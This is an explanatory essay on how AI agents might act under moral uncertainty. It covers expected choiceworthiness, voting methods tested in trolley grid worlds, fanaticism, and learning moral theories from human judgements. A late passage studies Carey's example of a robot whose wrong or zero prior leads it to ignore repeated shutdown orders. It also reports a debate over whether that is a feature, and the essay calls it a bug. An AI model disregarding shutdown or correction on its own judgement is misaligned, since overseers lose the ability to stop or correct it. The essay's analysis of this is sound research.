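The standard proposal treats moral theories much as a gambler treats horses. The agent has a credence Cᵢ in each theory, meaning the probability it gives to that theory. Each theory gives each action a a choiceworthiness Wᵢ(a), which measures how strong the reasons for the action are if the theory is right. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

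EC(a) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(a)

Suppose the household robot could tell a lie that would spare a guest some embarrassment. Under theory A, only happiness matters, and the lie scores 1. Under theory B, lying is forbidden, and the lie scores −10. Keeping quiet scores 0 under both. If the robot has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so the robot keeps quiet.

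But whoever wrote down theory A could have multiplied all its scores by ten, scoring the lie at 10. The total would then be 6 − 4 = 2, and the robot would lie. Theory A would not have changed, because it would still rank every action in the same order and by the same relative margins. MacAskill and his co-authors describe such scores as being on an interval scale. Temperature is a familiar example, since Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different units and zeros.

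To add the scores, the agent needs a common scale for happiness and honesty, and neither theory provides one. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the content of the theories, including their accounts of what makes an action right, should determine how to compare them. This looks promising for similar theories. For example, two theories that disagree only about whether animals count could both measure other actions by their effects on people. It is much less clear what a theory about happiness and a theory about duty have in common.

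An agent could avoid comparing theories by following the one in which it has the most credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several objections to this rule, known as My Favourite Theory. Under the rule, an agent that is 49 per cent sure some animals matter morally may still do them massive harm for a tiny human benefit. What the rule recommends also depends on how finely philosophers divide theories. Someone who distinguishes hundreds of versions of each may follow one in which they have less than 1 per cent credence. The rule can also recommend a series of actions that is worse in expectation, according to every theory, than another available series, and one of its defenders has since abandoned it for this reason.

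### Letting the theories vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) looked for a way to give each theory influence in proportion to the agent's credence in it, whatever scale the theory uses. They tested their methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley moves one square at a time towards X people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander by standing on a switch in time. Other versions add a large man whom the agent can push onto the track, a guard the agent must lie to before it can push the man, or a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only people whom the agent harms by acting.

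The agent's choice depends on the scale used for each theory's scores. With five people on the track and equal credence in each theory, diverting the trolley has an expected choiceworthiness of −1 and doing nothing has −2.5, so the agent diverts it. If the deontological theory scores diverting at −10 instead of −1, the expected choiceworthiness of diverting falls to −5.5 and the agent does nothing.

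Their first solution was Nash voting. Each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode, and a separate neural network for each theory learns to spend that budget for or against particular actions to the theory's advantage. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by the theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten makes no difference, because the same votes are still best for that theory.

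Nash voting has two serious faults. In the basic game, each theory spends its whole budget on its preferred action however much is at stake, so the theory with more credence wins whether X is 2 or 10. (If the agent expects a second trolley, a theory has some reason to save votes for it.) Nash voting also tends to reject compromises. In one game the agent has three options:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
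|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nobody's first choice but is tolerable to both theories. Apart from small training errors, Nash voting never chose it.

Their second method, variance voting, doesn't allow tactics. It converts each theory's long-run values Q into votes by measuring them against the average and dividing by their typical spread:

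vote for a = Σᵢ Cᵢ × [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ

Here μ is the theory's average value for the actions available in that state, and σ² is the variance of those values, averaged over the states the agent meets. If X is always 5 and the whole game is a single choice, σ is about 1.7 for both theories in the table. With equal credences, diverting the trolley scores 0.39 and the other two actions score −0.20 each. The agent would choose to divert the trolley, the compromise, as long as its credence in utilitarianism was between 25 and 75 per cent.

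However, adding an option that neither theory favours can change the result of variance voting. Doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so both theories rule it out. But including it greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, which shrinks the utilitarian vote on everything else. In a simplified version, where each game is one choice and X is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, an agent with equal credences diverts the trolley once X passes about 6. When doomsday is also possible, X would have to pass 32. In the full experiment, too, adding doomsday made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

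Deleting options that every theory rejects would work here, but it would fail if the agent had any credence in a third theory that favoured doomsday. There may be no complete solution, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule that doesn't involve chance can't satisfy two attractive conditions together unless it lets one voter decide everything. The first condition is that the agent never chooses an action when there is another that every theory prefers. The second is that adding an option the agent doesn't choose never changes its choice among the rest. Variance voting meets the first condition. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but haven't proved, that Nash voting meets only the second.

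An agent could pick an ethical theory at random each time it acts, with probabilities equal to its credences, but it would then risk acting on a theory it thinks very unlikely. If it has 0.1 per cent credence in a theory that favours shutting down the internet for ever, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will have shut down the internet after 1,000 choices.

The game with the guard revealed a problem that philosophers rarely face, because they usually consider one decision at a time. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action at the next step, but an agent that follows several theories may not take the action that is best under any particular one. When Ecoffet and Lehman used ordinary Q-learning, the utilitarian theory voted to lie to the guard on the assumption that the agent would then push the man, but it often lost the next vote. The agent then had lied without pushing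 the man, which is pointless or worse under both theories. Learning from the action the agent actually takes next removed the problem, apart from slight instabilities in training.

These experiments expose trade-offs better than they rank the methods. Each result comes from a single training run. Nash voting was often unstable, and when it was, Ecoffet and Lehman showed the stage of training they thought most representative. The agents also didn't learn any ethics, since the designers wrote both theories and the credences came from outside the agent. A designer can change the credences without retraining the agent, but Ecoffet and Lehman leave open how an agent might revise them from its own experience.

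### When a tiny credence decides everything

Even if all the theories shared a scale, a theory to which the agent gives very little credence could determine what it does by assigning enormous stakes to the choice. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms in a burning building. The room on the right contains a collapsed person. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are inside. The robot's utilitarian theory favours the left, where the expected number of people saved is two, while its deontological theory imposes an absolute duty to the person it can see.

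| Room | Utilitarian score (credence 0.99) | Deontological score (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against the theory that has 99 per cent of its credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is always vulnerable in this way. For any initial set of theories and actions, and any credence, however small, there are further theories that would determine the agent's choices even if they had no more than that credence.

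They propose two remedies. The first removes the highest and lowest scores for each action, up to a fixed share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. With a share of 10 per cent, the deontological scores drop out and the robot goes left. The second uses the credence-weighted median score, so no group of theories with less than half the credence can dominate in this way.

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median has a serious drawback, because a theory with more than half the credence determines the result whatever the others imply. In the animal example, an agent that was 51 per cent sure that animals didn't matter would again harm them for a trivial benefit. Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

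But ignoring small credences is not obviously right either. If there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody is inside a building, a demolition crew should not blow it up. The firefighting robot's decision looks absurd because nobody has given a reason for the −10,000. The crew can search the building, but the robot can't check whether abandoning the person on the right is 10,000 times as bad as a utilitarian's unit of harm or only ten times.

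Another approach is to limit the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how to represent an absolute ban on killing innocent people without infinite stakes. Killing scores −1,000, and the benefits of saving lives never add up to more than 100. Saving any number of lives then can't justify a certain killing, but saving enough of them can justify up to a 10 per cent risk of killing. The limits make this theory less able to override others, but someone still has to choose both numbers, and the limits make an agent extremely averse to risk when it is already close to the maximum benefit.

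### Changing credences to suit the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose that an agent should adjust its credences for each action, depending on how well each theory works in the circumstances. Suppose the firefighting robot is now in a hospital in a country under blockade. The room on the left holds scarce insulin, which might save many diabetics if the blockade continues. The room on the right holds an unconscious patient. The robot predicts that the blockade will last, but its forecast is unreliable because it has limited computing power and little time.

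In Szabo and Modgil's example, the starting credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the left room, they give the utilitarian evaluation a reliability of 0.1 and the deontological one a reliability of 1. Multiplying each credence by the matching reliability gives 0.06 and 0.4. Rescaled to add up to one, the credences become about 0.13 in utilitarianism and 0.87 in deontology. For the right room, the forecast doesn't matter, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Other circumstances could count against rules. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park deserves less weight when an ambulance needs to reach an injured person.

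Szabo and Modgil prove and defend an odd consequence of this, which is that the robot can choose an action that scores worse under all its theories. Suppose that the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under one theory, and 4 and 3 under another. The left room is 1 point better under both, so any fixed credences would favour it. But if the credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the left room scores 2.2 overall and the right scores 2.61.

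Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. In their account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to the departments that were hardest to enter. This analogy seems to count against their proposal. The figures for each department were the better guide to whether departments were treating women unfairly, so by the same reasoning the robot should trust the comparison within each theory and go left.

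A utilitarian can also handle a bad forecast more simply, by lowering the number of lives the insulin is expected to save when the robot is unsure whether anyone will need it. A robot's inability to predict a blockade is no evidence that utilitarianism is false. Szabo and Modgil might reply that their credences represent the share of people who support using a theory, not whether it is true, and that people might well support utilitarianism less where nobody can foresee the consequences. They also don't claim that agents ought to use their particular formulas.

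### What a moral observation would have to be

"Credence" here can mean either the probability that a theory is true or the share of people who endorse it. A survey can measure how many people endorse a theory. To estimate the probability that the theory is true, a Bayesian agent needs to know how probable each observation would be if it were true.

Theories about the world assign probabilities to observations, but it is hard to see how ethical theories could. If a trolley kills five people, utilitarianism implies that this was worse than one death, but not that it was unlikely. The deaths were equally probable whichever ethical theory is true, so seeing them doesn't change the agent's credences in those theories. MacAskill and his co-authors say little about what credences people should have in moral theories, because they are asking how to act given those credences.

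The most promising evidence is what people judge to be right or wrong. Suppose one theory says that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, another says that it is right, and nine out of ten people condemn it. If each person independently gets such questions right with probability 0.8, each condemnation favours the first theory by 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and the single approval favours the second by the same amount. Together, the ten judgements favour the first theory by 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1. If people are right only half the time, the judgements favour neither theory. If they are right 40 per cent of the time, the same judgements favour the second theory by about 26 to 1.

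The agent can't tell from the judgements alone which of these figures to use. Nine condemnations are just as probable if pushing is wrong and people are 80 per cent accurate as they are if pushing is right and people are 20 per cent accurate. A similar problem arose with the woman with reversed values, whose behaviour fitted two opposite explanations equally well. Inconsistency provides a partial check. A person who contradicts herself on 30 per cent of cases when she judges them twice can't be more than 85 per cent accurate, since one verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong. But consistency doesn't show that a person is accurate, because she could give the wrong verdict every time.

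An agent that learns which theory is true from human judgements therefore relies on at least four premises:

1. There is a fact about which theory is right.
2. People are more likely to condemn an act if it is wrong than if it isn't.
3. The agent knows roughly how much more likely, and how far people's mistakes have a common source.
4. The right theory is among those to which the agent gives some probability.

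The third premise matters because ten people who all learned the same view at the same school are not independent witnesses. If the school is right with probability 0.8 and they simply repeat what it taught them, their agreement favours its view by 4 to 1. Agreement among ten independent witnesses, each right with probability 0.8, would favour it by about a million to 1. Without the second premise, the agent can still learn a great deal, but only about people's moral opinions.

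A moral realist, who believes that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, accepts the first premise and has to defend the second. The usual challenge is that evolution and upbringing would have led people to the same moral judgements whatever the moral facts were. If so, those judgements are equally probable under every theory and are not evidence for any of them. A realist can reply that some judgements, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun, are more certain than any argument against them. An agent could use these to find out which people judge well, and then trust those people on harder questions. This is reasonable, but nearly all theories agree about the easy cases. A person who gets them right could be following any of those theories, so her record doesn't show whether she will be right about the footbridge case.

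Constructivists hold that moral truth depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for instance if they were informed, impartial and free from pressure. They also accept the first premise, at least where such agreement exists, and the second is then almost true by definition for people in those conditions. Real people's judgements are evidence to the extent that those conditions would not change them. Researchers can partly test this by giving people more facts, more time and the best opposing arguments, and seeing whether their judgements change. But no experiment can establish which conditions are suitable, so two constructivists who disagree about whether people should judge without knowing their own wealth could draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

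Someone who only wants the agent to agree with people can drop the first premise. The hypotheses are then about what people think, such as whether most adults in a country condemn the push, and people's judgements are direct evidence. This has the advantage that the agent can find errors in its model by predicting verdicts it hasn't yet heard, but it has no way to discover that the people themselves are mistaken. In the society where Huckleberry Finn grew up, it would have learned that helping Jim escape was wrong, and it would have been correct by the standard of agreement with people.

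Armstrong's theory of value learning is compatible with all three positions. He takes no realist stance, and treats a moral fact as any fact that the agent's programmers have told it to consider relevant to its morality. He notes that a realist might prefer formulas containing the probability that a utility function is true, instead of the probability that it is "correct" in this technical sense. But he describes only what the agent does, because an agent could ignore the true morality even if there were one. His results therefore don't guarantee good answers to the agent's moral questions, although an agent that satisfies conservation of expected ethics has no incentive to rig those answers. His formulas also allow the agent to remain unsure after it has collected all the morally relevant information, which seems sensible.

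### What the prior rules out

The fourth premise concerns the prior. Enough evidence can usually overcome a very small prior, but no amount can overcome a prior of zero. If a theory starts at one in a million and each judgement favours it by 4 to 1, ten judgements bring it to roughly even odds. But an agent that considers only two theories, neither of which gives any weight to animals, has in effect given every other theory a prior of zero, so it will never learn that animals matter. It will interpret every protest on their behalf as a mistake, or as support for whichever of its two theories fits the protest less badly.

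Robots have a similar problem when they learn from people who correct them by hand. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even methods that track uncertainty fail if the person's true goal is not among the robot's hypotheses, because they estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

A designer could add the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is right. Suppose this hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and gives every verdict a probability of 0.5. If people then deliver five verdicts, and every listed theory gave each of them a probability of only 0.1, the probability that none of the theories is right rises to about 97 per cent. The agent would then have good reason to think its list was badly wrong and to ask for help, but it still wouldn't know what to do, because the added hypothesis doesn't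 score any actions.

There is also no neutral way to spread the prior over the theories the designer lists. If each theory gets an equal share, and the list contains one version of utilitarianism and five of deontology, deontology starts with a probability of 5/6. If the designer notices a subtle distinction and adds a sixth version, that probability rises to 6/7, although nobody has found any new evidence for deontology.

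A bad prior can also make an agent resist correction. The faulty robot in Carey's shutdown example had a sign error in its reward function, but Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem if the example were changed trivially. With the wrong prior, the robot's posterior can remain wrong.

Carey's numbers can be used to compare a very small prior with a prior of zero. The safe action is worth 1, and the risky one is worth either 2 or −50. A robot that maximises expected value should choose the safe action if the probability of −50 is above 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent. Suppose the robot expects the human to give the wrong order one time in 200, with each mistake independent of the others. If its prior for −50 is one in a million, her first order to choose the safe action raises the probability to only 0.02 per cent, and the robot still takes the risky action. A second order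 raises it to 3.8 per cent, and the robot obeys. If its prior is zero, the robot treats every such order as a mistake and takes the risky action however many times she repeats the order.

An agent that is certain of a moral theory would treat its critics in the same way, since this follows from its prior by Bayes' rule. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether it is a feature or a bug when a value-learning agent ignores an order to shut down because it thinks the human is mistaken. The risk of a misspecified prior is a reason to call it a bug. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such an agent will obey shutdown orders under a set of conditions, including that people never ask it to shut down unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything the human has observed.

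As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggested letting the agent obey at first and act on its own judgement only once its model had predicted people's orders accurately. Carey replies that an agent can predict perfectly and still misunderstand. Suppose its model doesn't distinguish between a good action and a bad one. If people always choose the good one, the agent's predictions will be correct, but it could then perform the bad one itself. For example, a robot without the concept of ownership could correctly predict that each guest will take a coat, without recognising that guests take only their own, and then take somebody else's.

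### Teachers who disagree

The people teaching an agent rarely all agree, and its response depends heavily on which of the two meanings of credence it uses. Suppose seven of ten teachers condemn an act and three approve of it. If credence is the share of people who hold a view, the agent's credences are 0.7 and 0.3, and the minority keeps some influence over what it does. If credence is the probability that a view is true, and the agent assumes that each teacher is independently right with probability 0.8, the evidence favours the majority by 4⁴, or 256 to 1. From even priors, the agent's credence in the majority view rises to 99.6 per cent. With a hundred teachers divided in the same proportions, the agent would be practically certain.

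So an agent that looks for moral truth in this way can be less tolerant of disagreement than one designed only to represent people. The problem comes largely from assuming that people's errors are independent. Separate random mistakes are not the most likely explanation for decades of disagreement about abortion or euthanasia. A better model would allow for shared influences and leave the agent less certain.

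Catholic theologians argued at length about how to act when the Church Fathers disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in the seventeenth century, Jansenists held that people should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. An agent that followed the Jansenist rule could do almost nothing if it listened to enough teachers, since somebody objects to almost everything. The Jesuit rule would let it do what it liked on any question that divided its teachers equally.

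Giving some teachers more weight doesn't avoid the problem, because whoever assigns the weights needs a way to recognise moral expertise. The choice of teachers can also settle the answer in advance. If a company invites ten people because they all condemn lying, their agreement isn't evidence that lying is wrong, because they would have condemned it whichever theory was true. A Bayesian agent that knew how the company had picked them would realise this, but one that mistook them for a random sample would become almost certain that lying is wrong. The same sampling mistake can mislead a child who doesn't realise that her teacher notices hitting more often than standing by.

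If the aim is to represent people, someone must also decide which people to include. Szabo and colleagues want an agent's ethics to reflect the society it serves, partly because a society is unlikely to accept machines that ignore its views. That is a good reason to consult widely, but a survey reaches only those who can answer it. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions while unsure how to weigh the interests of present and future people. A poll of the present population would leave out future people entirely. Adding representatives for them, or for animals, would require first deciding that they count and how much they count.

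Teachers can also give reasons, which are lost if the agent only counts verdicts. In an example from Szabo and Modgil, a digital assistant helps Sally choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. She asks about carbon emissions and then leans towards Malaga. The assistant reminds her that she used to insist on good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She answers that sustainability matters more this time, because the weather will be lovely and she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant has learned when her priorities change, which it could not have learned from her choice alone, and Sally may understand her own values better after defending them. Two teachers who disagreed about the footbridge could question each other in the same way, and might find that one of them had overlooked something. If they understood each other perfectly and still disagreed, the agent would still have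 to decide how far to trust each of them.
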